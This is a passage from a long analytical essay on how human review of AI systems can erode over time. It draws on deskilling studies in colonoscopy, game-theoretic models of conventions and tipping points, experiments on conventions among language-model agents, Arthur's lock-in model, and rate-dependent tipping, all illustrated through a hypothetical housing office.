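The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

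Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist, so they had already learned the skill. But the study did not assign procedures at random, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in a comment to the UK's Science Media Centre that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so heavier workloads could explain some of the decline (also carried by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

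A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% interval) |
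|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Both intervals exclude the Polish estimate of 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size seems unlikely, but the two studies counted different growths. The trial had no control group, and some of the less experienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase.

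Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. Their trial can't confirm this, because nobody measured how the doctors performed without AI during the AI phase. Their skill may have declined and recovered, or never declined at all. The experienced doctors detected no more with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much.

AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. In school mathematics, the design of the tool seems to matter. Park and colleagues cite a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on an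 exam without AI. A version that gave hints without answers eliminated the gap.

Park and colleagues calculate a forgetting rate from the 17%, but a comparison with other students can't distinguish those who forgot the material from those who never learned it. This matters for the housing office because experienced caseworkers might keep their judgement while new recruits never develop it.

All this evidence bears mainly on whether practice maintains skill. The trap also requires reliance to grow because the AI outperforms the person, but in the colonoscopy studies the timetable largely determined when doctors had AI. The approval data on coding agents show people giving agents more freedom but don't measure what those people can still do alone. Huang and Vishnoi propose tracking reliance and skill in the same people, estimating the boundary, and checking whether people on opposite sides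 of it diverge. Their worked example uses made-up data.

### A learner who sees the trap

The model's lack of strategic choice suits the housing office in one respect. The three-regime model required caseworkers to discount the future and forecast full automation. In this model, a caseworker only needs to notice whether the AI's recommendations have turned out better than her own decisions. She can end up delegating fully without ever considering it, and a small difference in her early habits can determine whether she does.

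The model also describes out-of-equilibrium adjustment, which a Nash equilibrium leaves out. Both end states are strategic equilibria for someone who cares only about the next task, because a fully skilled learner gains nothing by delegating it and an unskilled one gains nothing by doing it herself. In between, the learner isn't playing a best response even for the next task. At time 5, the AI is better than she is, but she still does about a third of her tasks herself.

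Huang and Vishnoi prove that with a fixed AI skill, the learner can't cycle forever and must approach one of the resting points. They also consider AI that keeps improving, which moves the boundary of the high-skill basin. A learner who was safely inside the basin can then end up outside it without changing her habits.

The more serious omission is foresight. Over the ten units of time in the table, the learner's losses add up to about 2.9 with AI and 0.8 without it. If she could see those totals and cared about the whole period, she would stop delegating. Telling her about the trap could therefore get her out of it, because the skill is her own. With the knowledge externality, a warning changes nothing because most of the benefit of learning goes to other people.

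Huang and Vishnoi represent foresight by adding a constant to the AI's loss in the second equation. In the default case, a constant of 0.11 makes the learner act as though the AI's skill were 0.4 instead of 0.5, so she starts on the safe side of the boundary and becomes fully skilled. However, the modeller chooses this constant. A learner who really looked ahead would work out how much her future skill was worth, and would presumably be most careful near the boundary. She might also ask her manager for harder cases or agree with a colleague to keep practising, but the equations don't include either option.

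### From one learner to an office

An office's average skill doesn't change the way one person's skill does. Suppose ten caseworkers all start with a skill of 0.4, and five delegate 20% of their work while the other five delegate 30%. The first five become fully skilled and the other five lose all their skill, so the office's average settles at 0.5, which is not an end state for any individual. A single learner who started at 0.4 and delegated the office's average of 25% would be just above the boundary and would lose all her skill.

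The office can still catch the AI system's mistakes if it sends doubtful files to the five skilled caseworkers. If it assigns files at random, half of them go to caseworkers who can't spot those mistakes.

Staff turnover also affects how fast skill declines. At each step, Park and colleagues' simulation replaces 2% of people with newcomers whose skill equals the current average, so each decline lowers the starting point of the next recruits. This assumption might fit a trade that people learn entirely on the job. When newcomers instead had a fixed skill of 0.5, skill declined more slowly towards the same dependence.

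Hiring changes Sahoo's conclusion more. With full delegation and unused capacity, his institution keeps 83% of its capacity each year, so its capacity approaches zero. If it also restored 5% of its original capacity each year by hiring and training, capacity would settle at about 29% of the original level. Sahoo would reply that institutions won't pay for this when they also need money for crises and AI systems. Testing that claim about incentives would require a model in which somebody sets the budget.

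In another respect the housing office may be worse off than Huang and Vishnoi's learner, because it learns of the AI system's mistakes mainly through appeals, whereas the learner finds out how good each result was. Suppose a caseworker sees all of the loss from her own mistakes but only 36% of the loss from the AI system's. A system with a skill of 0.5 then appears to have a skill of 0.7, so a caseworker with a skill of 0.6 relies on it more and more even though she is better. Huang and Vishnoi show that overestimating AI enlarges the low-skill basin. They hold the overestimate constant, but in the office it would probably grow, since caseworkers who lose skill also notice fewer of the system's mistakes.

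The office could measure this directly. If it hid the AI system's recommendation on one randomly chosen file in twenty, and had someone later review both the caseworker's decision and the hidden recommendation, it would learn how skilled each caseworker still was and how good the system was. The caseworkers would also get some practice, though Park and colleagues' simulations suggest that practicing on 5% of files would be far too little to maintain their skill.

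## How conventions shift: random mistakes, tipping points and groups of language models

Huang and Vishnoi's learner ignores what her colleagues do, whereas checking is worthwhile for Ana only if Ben checks too. Checking is then a convention, a practice people follow because they expect others to. In the best-known theory, which convention a group reaches depends on random mistakes.

### Counting mistakes

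Suppose the housing office and the council tax office pass files to each other. Each office either reviews the AI system's output or approves it automatically. The payoffs are invented, and the housing office's payoff is listed first.

| | Tax office reviews | Tax office approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Housing office reviews** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Housing office approves** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

A unit that reviews alone gets no benefit from the effort, because the other unit keeps sending it files full of errors. It is a Nash equilibrium for both units to review, and also for both to approve. Both units prefer the equilibrium in which they review.

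Now let there be many units, each of which deals with all the others and uses one practice for everybody. If a share *q* of the others review, reviewing pays 4*q* on average and approving pays 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − *q*. Reviewing is the better reply only if *q* is at least 0.6. A unit that has no idea what the others will do, and puts the odds at even, should approve, since that pays 2.5 and reviewing pays 2. Game theorists therefore call approving the risk-dominant equilibrium, although reviewing pays everyone more. (Ana and Ben's table has no such asymmetry, because checking there is the better reply whenever at least half of one's colleagues check.)

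*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993), published in the same issue of *Econometrica*, examine what happens to such a group over a very long time. The players in both models don't plan ahead. In Young's model, each player makes the best reply to incomplete information about what others have done, and occasionally makes a mistake. If nobody made mistakes, the group would stay forever at whichever convention it reached first. Because mistakes can move the group out of either convention, the analyst counts how many it takes to leave each one.

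Ten units are enough to show the method. Each unit reconsiders its practice about once a month, and no two do so at the same time. It chooses the better reply to what the other nine are doing, but with 5% probability it does the opposite by mistake. Reviewing is the better reply if at least six of the other nine review.

When all ten review, four mistakes can end the convention if they occur before anyone corrects them. Each of the six remaining reviewers then sees only five others reviewing, so it switches when its turn comes. When all ten approve, it takes six mistakes to bring reviewing back. In the long run, this group is at full approval 361 times as often as at full review. If the probability of a mistake is 1%, the ratio is 9,801, and it grows without limit as mistakes become rarer. Young calls an equilibrium stochastically stable if the group plays it almost all the time when mistakes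 are very rare. With two conventions, the stochastically stable one is the one that takes more mistakes to leave.

According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey of the field, the link between stochastic stability and risk dominance holds under fairly broad assumptions about how players adapt. An exception that matters for oversight arises when units meet in random pairs and then copy whichever unit did best. If two units that review by mistake happen to meet, they earn 4 while everybody else earns 3, so the whole group copies them. Robson and Vega-Redondo proved in 1996 that this kind of imitation selects the better convention, as *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023) recounts. A city could encourage such imitation by publishing each unit's results, but this would help only if the results showed the harm from unreviewed errors. Otherwise the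 units would copy whoever clears files fastest.

### Centuries of waiting

Stochastic stability is of little use for predicting the next ten years. If the ten units start at full review and mistakes have a probability of 5%, they take about 42 years on average to reach full approval. With twenty units, the shift requires eight mistakes instead of four, and the average wait is about 7,500 years. The theory correctly predicts which convention such a group will follow most of the time in the very long run, but no city department will last long enough for that to matter.

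Ellison (1993) made this objection precise in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*. He found that history largely determines play in a large population where everybody meets everybody, but that evolutionary forces may decide the outcome within a realistic time when players interact only with a few neighbours.

If the twenty units form a ring and each exchanges files only with the two beside it, a unit whose neighbours disagree sees half of them reviewing. That is less than the 60% at which it would review too, so it approves. One mistaken approver can therefore convert both its neighbours, although it may go back to reviewing before either of them reconsiders. Once two adjacent units approve, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the block grows by nearly two units a month. Nearly the whole ring will usually approve within a year, compared with 7,500 years when every unit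 deals with every other. A lone reviewer, by contrast, converts nobody, because its neighbours would review only if the units on both sides of them did.

Local contact therefore makes a good convention fragile here, because a bad one can spread from just a few units. A city could protect reviewing by having each unit exchange files with many others, but this would also protect automatic approval once that became the convention.

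### Language models that settle on a name

Researchers have long produced conventions and tipping points in experiments with people, and they now run similar experiments with AI. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) put 24 copies of a language model into a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its own last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a group.

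For each of the four models tested, groups still settled on a single letter. Three of the models took about 15 rounds, where a round is enough interactions for every agent to have had one or two turns. Groups of 200 agents reached a convention at a similar speed.

All letters had the same payoff, so neither payoffs nor risk dominance can explain which one became the convention. When the list contained only Q and M, agents with no history chose each about half the time, yet all 40 groups of Llama-3.1-70B agents settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. Testing one agent at the start of the game would not have revealed this bias.

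The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest minority that overturned the convention. The favoured letter is the one that groups of that model chose more often on their own.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the favoured letter | Needed to overturn the other letter |
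|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold was zero for Llama-3.1 groups because they abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. In the best-known experiment with people, from 2018, the threshold was about 25%.

Short memory partly explains why a minority can win. Suppose every ordinary agent plays whichever letter its last five partners used more often. By chance, a few will have met three committed agents among those five and will switch, which makes further switches more likely. In a large group that follows this rule, a committed minority of about 17% is enough to overturn the convention. But the rule treats all letters alike, so it cannot explain why one Llama-3 agent could overturn Q while it took six to overturn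 M.

These thresholds are rough. Each is based on ten runs, or three for Llama-3. For most of the models, a minority counted as successful only if it won within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have won given more time. All four models are now old, and they differ so much that it would be unwise to apply any of these figures to a current model.

The experiment still has a fairly direct counterpart in the ten-unit city. A unit that makes a mistake soon corrects it, but a unit that has built automatic approval into its software does not reconsider every month. If four of the ten units buy such software through ordinary purchases, approving will be the better reply for the other six, and they will follow without any committee having discussed the change.

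### Bigger groups, networks and people

Flint Ashery's team later simulated much larger groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They asked four models how likely they were to choose each of two words after every possible history of five interactions, which let them simulate huge groups without running the model each time. The larger the group, the more reliably it settled on the same word. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. This fits Ellison's point, since chance events in a large well-mixed group mostly cancel out. For two of the eleven word pairs, large Llama groups never settled on a word, so a convention isn't guaranteed even in this simple game.

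In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same choice probabilities for groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents placed on networks. When agents had few neighbours, groups took up to twelve times as long to form a convention, because neighbourhoods settled on different words and then had to reconcile them. Yet for most of the models, randomly placed minorities overturned an established convention more easily on a network than in a group where everyone met everyone. The opposite was true for Llama's favoured words.

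The committed agents' positions in the network mattered more. On the most unequal network, the median critical minority was 3% when committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. An auditor with limited time should therefore look first at the city department whose templates everybody else uses.

Conventions among AI agents may not carry over to people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of models developed shared ways of describing things, but mixed pairs did so less well. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 that included some AI agents. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's description. The researchers compared how similar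 the final descriptions were.

| Share of AI agents | Agreement at the end, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

When there were only a few agents, they adapted to the people and helped them agree. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other. At 75%, the group agreed strongly again, but on the agents' conventions. People in the group with few agents tended to see a sitting rabbit, while the group with many agents settled on triangles and squares.

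The people in the 75% group were less satisfied with the final description than those in the 12.5% group. Unlike people in the other mixed groups, they were also no longer reluctant to adopt wording from a partner they thought was an AI. Chen and colleagues describe the process as a series of "locally benign decisions", since no single exchange was coercive or manipulative.

That is close to what happens in the housing office, but the experiment compared groups with different shares of AI rather than following one group as its share rose. A group that already had a strong human convention might keep it at a much higher share of AI than it would take for a new group to adopt the agents' terms. The 12.5% condition also had only three agents, the 75% condition had only six people, and all the agents came from one model family.

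### Which mistakes?

The prediction that automatic approval wins in the long run assumes that units make mistakes equally often at both conventions. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) proved that if mistake rates can differ between conventions, then for any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, one can choose small mistake rates that bring the group arbitrarily close to it. We can therefore predict which convention wins by counting mistakes only if we have reason to think one pattern of mistakes is more likely than another.

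The paper's worked example is the two-unit table with every payoff doubled. At full review, every unit earns the highest payoff in the game, so units have little reason to experiment. At full approval, units might try reviewing in the hope that others will join them. In a large population, this difference reverses which convention is selected if the mistake rate near full review equals the rate near full approval raised to a power above 3/2.

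The ten units give the same figure, because six mistakes divided by four is 3/2. If units err 5% of the time when approving is the better reply, the group will be at full review more often than at full approval as long as they err less than about 1.2% of the time when reviewing is the better reply.

Bergin and Lipman noted that a fixed ratio between the two rates would not change the standard result, since the number of mistakes still determines the outcome as both rates approach zero. But real rates don't approach zero, and at 5%, a ratio of a little over four is enough to reverse the prediction. One office could plausibly make four times as many mistakes as another.

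One reply is to model why mistakes happen. Bergin and Lipman mention an argument, originally from the game theorist Roger Myerson, that mistakes that lose more should be rarer. A unit loses 2 by deviating from full review and 3 by deviating from full approval, so this argument makes approving even more secure, whereas the argument about experimentation favours reviewing. Both are plausible, and they give opposite answers for the same table, so theory alone doesn't settle the matter.

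The other reply is to measure the mistakes. For AI agents, researchers have come close to doing so. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed an agent the opinions of everyone else in its group and recorded which of two opinions it then chose. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fit one curve:

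*P* = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

Here *P* is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion. The group's balance of opinion, *m*, runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own leaning toward one opinion.

If *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2, an agent deviates 0.8% of the time when everyone holds the opinion the model is biased towards, and 3.9% of the time when everyone holds the other. Mistake rates therefore depend on the convention, as Bergin and Lipman suspected, but an analyst can estimate them instead of choosing them to get a particular answer. De Marzo and colleagues used their estimates to predict how many stubborn agents it would take to tip a group, and the simulations closely matched the predictions.

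Nobody has comparable figures for caseworkers. Researchers could collect them by recording how often units depart from the usual practice in cities where nearly all units review and in cities where nearly all approve automatically. If departures were much rarer where units review, that would be a good reason to doubt that automatic approval must eventually become the norm.

### Gradual steps, sudden moves

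These models represent one part of institutional drift very well. A city can move from reviewing to automatic approval without anyone wanting or foreseeing the change, because each unit only responds to what others are doing or makes an error. Unlike the three-regime model, these models don't assume that anyone compares whole futures. This is also a weakness, since units that saw a slide coming could agree to keep reviewing. Greif and Laitin doubted models in which people learn so short-sightedly.

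The long-run prediction is the same wherever the group starts, but history can affect the group's behavior in the time before it gets there. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept the opinion the stubborn agents had brought, although no agent remembered them. With a different pair of opinions, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Similarly, a temporary contractor who always approved could have a lasting effect on an office's conventions, or no lasting effect.

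The pace mostly doesn't match that of the housing office, which took five years to stop examining files. The ten units wait about 42 years on average, and during that time an observer would see a stable practice with an occasional lapse. Once only five units still review files, the rest of the shift takes a little over two months if nobody makes another mistake.

Large networks with local contact are an exception. Suppose thousands of units are arranged in a ring and the probability of a mistake is only 1 in 10,000. Blocks of approvers appear and slowly spread. About 10% of units approve after three years, half after eight and a half, and 90% after fifteen and a half. Each unit still switches abruptly, as each checker of AI output did in the earlier model, but the city's figures would show a steady decline.

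The game also stays fixed in the mistake model, although a theorist can let its payoffs change. If the AI system is poor, two units that both approve might get 2 each instead of 3. Leaving full review then takes five mistakes instead of four, and the average wait for ten units is about 630 years. As the system improves and the payoff rises to 3, the wait falls to 42 years, while every unit continues to review. The payoff plays the same role as Genoa's wealth, but the theorist still has to specify how it changes, because the mistake model doesn't explain this.

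A harder problem is that the model tracks only behaviour, while an oversight norm often includes a sense of duty. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticises studies that treat convergence among AI agents as proof of a norm, and looks separately at what agents expect others to do and what they think others approve of. Two cities could both review every file, one because its staff would be ashamed not to and the other because the software requires a click. The payoff table would look the same for both cities until the software stopped requiring that click.

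The ten-unit model's options are also fixed, so, like Ana and Ben's table, it cannot represent a slow change in what counts as reviewing. The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer, because people wrote their own descriptions rather than choosing from a list, so the content of the convention could change.

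## Complexity economics and the case against equilibrium

The ten units in the mistake model spend nearly all their time at one convention or the other, so a theorist only has to work out which one and for how long. Complexity economists doubt that much of economic life is like this. Unlike Kulveit, who objects to holding particular things fixed, such as preferences, they object to starting from equilibrium at all.

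### Why Arthur expects no rest

Economists have usually asked which actions are consistent with the outcome those actions together produce. In *Complexity economics* (2013), the economist W. Brian Arthur, who directed the Santa Fe Institute's first research programme, instead asks how people react to the outcome and how their reactions then change it. On a busy road, for example, a given number of cars per mile implies a certain equilibrium speed. But if one driver brakes, the cars behind bunch up, and a jam travels backwards along the road before it clears. Solving only for the equilibrium speed would not reveal the jam.

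Arthur gives two main reasons why an economy keeps producing such disturbances by itself. The first is that people often face ill-defined problems. Someone who invests in a new technology may not know how well it will work, how the government will regulate it or who will enter the market. She has no basis for assigning probabilities, so she has no best choice to find. She also has to guess what other people are guessing, and each person's response changes the situation for everyone else.

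The other reason is that new technologies create openings for further technologies. The steam locomotive replaced horse-drawn trains, created a need for iron rails and railway companies, and ruined many canals. Arthur counts laws and organisations as technologies too, since people also build them from existing parts for a purpose. On this view, the housing office's AI system starts a sequence that might include appeal advisers, new audit rules and software that writes applications.

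On the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page, Arthur says that systems sometimes settle and sometimes don't, which makes equilibrium a special case of a more general theory. He and his colleagues built an artificial stock market in which simulated investors try out forecasting rules and drop those that fail. When investors explored new rules slowly, the market settled at the textbook equilibrium. When they explored faster, bubbles and crashes appeared, and when they explored faster still, prices became chaotic.

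His argument conflates the two meanings of equilibrium. He says that a pattern that gives nobody a reason to change their behaviour is "therefore" in stasis. But Ana and Ben have no reason to start checking when their skill is 0.6, and their skill still falls for decades. The parties in Callander and Martin's model also keep changing policy while playing a Markov perfect equilibrium.

Arthur responds to such cases by saying that some economists put an "equilibrium wrapper" around a process that never settles, and he counts their models as essentially nonequilibrium. Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions, since by his, many game theorists already study nonequilibrium. The rest is about how much people know. In Callander and Martin's model, the parties know how fast laws decay and what each side wants, and Arthur thinks real people seldom know that much.

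### How early purchases lock in a technology

Arthur's best-known model shows how small early events can decide which technology a whole market uses. He worked it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Suppose housing offices across a country replace their software one at a time. System A advises caseworkers, and system B decides claims by itself. Cautious offices prefer A and hurried offices prefer B, but each system also improves as more offices use it. In these invented payoffs, *a* and *b* are the numbers of offices that have already bought A and B.

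| | Buys A | Buys B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious office** | 10 + 2*a* | 5 + 2*b* |
| **Hurried office** | 5 + 2*a* | 10 + 2*b* |

Once A leads by three offices, even a hurried office does better with A. Its purchase widens the lead, so every later office also buys A. The same happens if B leads by three. The order in which offices buy can therefore matter more than their preferences, as it does for these six offices, three of each kind.

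| Order of purchase | What the six offices buy |
|---|---|
| Three cautious, then three hurried | A, A, A, A, A, A |
| Three hurried, then three cautious | B, B, B, B, B, B |
| Alternating, cautious first | A, B, A, B, A, B |

If each new buyer is equally likely to be cautious or hurried, A's lead goes up or down by one at random until it reaches 3 or −3. The chance that A wins is (lead + 3)/6. It starts at one-half, rises to two-thirds if the first buyer is cautious, and rises to five-sixths if the second is cautious too. Lock-in takes nine purchases on average. Arthur's "small events" are whatever the observer doesn't know, such as the dates on which old contracts expire, so he doesn't assume that the order of buyers is truly random.

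Lock-in depends on increasing returns. If each system got worse with use, perhaps because its support staff were overstretched, offices would choose whichever system had fewer users. The market would end up split evenly, and the early purchases would not affect the final shares.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all offices are alike. A is worth 10 to a buyer, plus 1 for each earlier buyer of A, and B is worth 8, plus 3 for each earlier buyer of B. The first office buys A, because 10 is more than 8, and every later office follows. After twenty purchases, A is worth 30 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 68 if the first twenty offices had chosen it. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 to the first office would have started B off. After twenty purchases of A, the government would have to subsidise eight offices in a row to switch the market to B, at a total of slightly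 more than 92. Foresight may not help, because rational expectations about what others will buy can make lock-in worse, as Arthur (1989) points out.

Arthur's favourite real example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which its inventor designed to stop the keys of early typewriters from jamming. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputes this example, arguing that the evidence for a better keyboard was weak. It is much easier to show that a market has locked in to a technology than to show that the technology is inferior.

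Arthur was right in his 1983 paper that standard theory can locate the possible equilibria but often can't predict which one the market will reach. His claim elsewhere that equilibrium economics can't produce lock-in is too strong. After lock-in, each office is making its best choice given what the others have bought, so the market is in a strategic equilibrium as well as a steady state. Arthur adds a theory of equilibrium selection. In his model, later mistakes are unlikely to undo a large lead, however many there are, whereas in Young's model they eventually overturn any convention.

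The model also contains little drift, because each office buys once and never reconsiders. It helps explain why a country might find it hard to return to advisory systems, but explaining why caseworkers who have an advisory system stop reading files would require a different model.

### Learning that never settles

A stronger objection to equilibrium is that people who learn from experience may never reach one. Suppose the housing office's auditor checks either rent claims or income claims each month, and a busy caseworker can read only one kind carefully. He wants to catch her neglecting something, and she wants to be careful with whatever he checks. If he checks rent, she starts reading rent claims carefully. He then switches to income, she follows, and he goes back to rent. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, but two people who each respond to the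 other's last move will repeat this cycle forever.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked how common such behaviour is. They generated games at random, with two players and 50 possible moves each, and let both players learn by a rule that economists have fitted to experiments with people. Each player keeps a score *Q* for every move and updates it by

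*Q* (next) = (1 − *α*) × *Q* (now) + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy

The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(*βQ*). A high *α* means a short memory, and a high *β* means a small difference in scores has a large effect on behaviour.

Some pairs of players settled on fixed strategies and others cycled. In a large range of cases, play was chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in starting strategies grew until play became unpredictable. Learning was most stable when memories were short and one player gained what the other lost, and least stable when memories were long and the two players' payoffs were unrelated. Estimates of *α* and *β* from experiments suggest that real people may be near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used games with few moves.

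Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, tested six learning rules, including one in which players try to anticipate their opponent's next move. They ran each rule on 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player, from 100 starting points per game. Loops like the auditor's were a fairly good predictor of how often learning failed to settle. Such loops become more common as games become larger and more competitive. Among games with 10 moves per player and strongly opposed interests (a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs), only 2.7% had no loops.

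In the auditor's loop, each player makes each choice half the time, so the equilibrium predicts the averages correctly. Pangallo and colleagues found that this doesn't hold in general. When learning failed to settle, players' expectations didn't match the outcomes even on average.

Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that these results depend on whether real situations resemble random games, and they note that coordination games contain no loops. Ana and Ben's table and the game between the housing and tax offices are both coordination games. Non-convergence is therefore least likely for oversight norms that colleagues follow because they expect one another to, and more likely where interests conflict, as between an auditor and the people he audits.

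Evidence on larger groups is mixed. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) reports that complicated learning paths become more likely as the number of players grows. But Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, found that convergence depends heavily on the order in which players move. If players take turns in a fixed order, their best replies almost never lead to a pure Nash equilibrium (one without random choices) in large games. If the next player to move is drawn at random and there are more than two players, they reach one in almost every large game that has one. Colleagues rarely reconsider their habits in a fixed order, so some irregularity may help them reach an equilibrium.

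*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about continuous rules that determine players' next strategies from their current ones, without chance or memory. For one game with three moves per player, no such rule brings players to the Nash equilibria from every starting point. The equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of possible strategies has no hole in it. Very roughly, a rule that drew every point onto the loop would have to tear the space, just as nobody can pull a whole rubber sheet onto its own rim without ripping it.

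The theorem relies on a game with exact coincidences among its payoffs, which almost no game has. Milionis and colleagues extended the result to a range of similar games without such coincidences, but only for rules that must converge to approximate equilibria. The theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance, so it doesn't apply to Young's players, who make random mistakes.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the original proof needs both the coincidences and a strict definition of convergence. Without the coincidences, the simple rule of picking an equilibrium and moving straight towards it always works. But the players must already know where an equilibrium is, and no known method finds one quickly in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule guaranteed to work will be similarly hard to compute, but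 they don't prove this in general.

Even if learning never settled, that would only partly explain what happens in the housing office. The caseworkers check less each year, whereas a cycle returns to where it began and chaotic play has no lasting direction. A theory of drift needs a cause that pushes in one direction, such as fading skill or improving software.

### When the target moves too fast

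Climate scientists have studied systems that fail because conditions change too quickly. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip. A slow change can destroy the steady state, as happens in the knowledge-collapse model when AI accuracy passes about 0.36. Random disturbances can push a system out of its basin, as mistakes do in Young's model. In the third, rate-dependent tipping, the steady state survives but moves too fast for the system to follow.

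Their simplest example of the last kind is

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *λ*)² − *μ*

where *x* is the state of the system and *λ* is an outside condition that rises at a steady rate *r*. Let *μ* be 1. If *λ* is frozen at any value, there is a stable steady state at *x* + *λ* = −1 and a basin boundary at *x* + *λ* = 1. The frozen system always has somewhere to settle, whatever the value of *λ*.

When *λ* rises, the steady state falls at the rate *r*, and *x* has to follow it. But (*x* + *λ*)² can't be negative, so *x* can never fall at a rate faster than 1. The table shows a system that starts at its steady state.

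| Time | *x* + *λ* when *r* = 0.5 | *x* + *λ* when *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
| 2 | −0.72 | −0.12 |
| 3 | −0.71 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| 5 | −0.71 | 0.85 |
| 6 | −0.71 | 11.83 |

At the slower rate, the system falls a little behind and then keeps pace. At the faster rate, it keeps falling further behind and diverges to infinity shortly after time 6. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) illustrates this with a landscape of hills and valleys that shifts while a ball stays roughly where it was, so the ball ends up on a different slope.

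As a loose illustration, let −*x* stand for how far a city has adapted its safeguards and *λ* for how far its AI systems have changed. If the AI systems stopped changing, the safeguards would settle at a comfortable margin ahead of them. The city loses its safeguards only because the AI systems change faster than it can adapt. If *λ* stopped rising at time 5, when *x* + *λ* is 0.85, *x* + *λ* would return to its steady state. By time 5.2 it has crossed the boundary at 1, and a pause would no longer prevent the loss.

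A moderate rate of change also shrinks the basin. With *r* at 0.5, the boundary moves from 1 to about 0.71, so a system that starts at 0.8 escapes, although it would recover if conditions were fixed. Someone who maps the basins by studying an institution in stable years will therefore overestimate its safety.

Ashwin and colleagues also supply a reply to the critics of equilibrium. Let *y* be *x* + *λ*, the system's position relative to the moving condition. Then

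d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − *μ* + *r*

and this equation has ordinary steady states as long as *r* is below *μ*. At *r* = *μ* they merge and disappear, exactly as in tipping of the familiar kind. Steady-state analysis works perfectly well here, provided the analyst studies how far the system has fallen behind instead of where it is. This relies on *λ* rising steadily, however. If the pace of change varies, there is no equally simple way to restore a fixed steady state.

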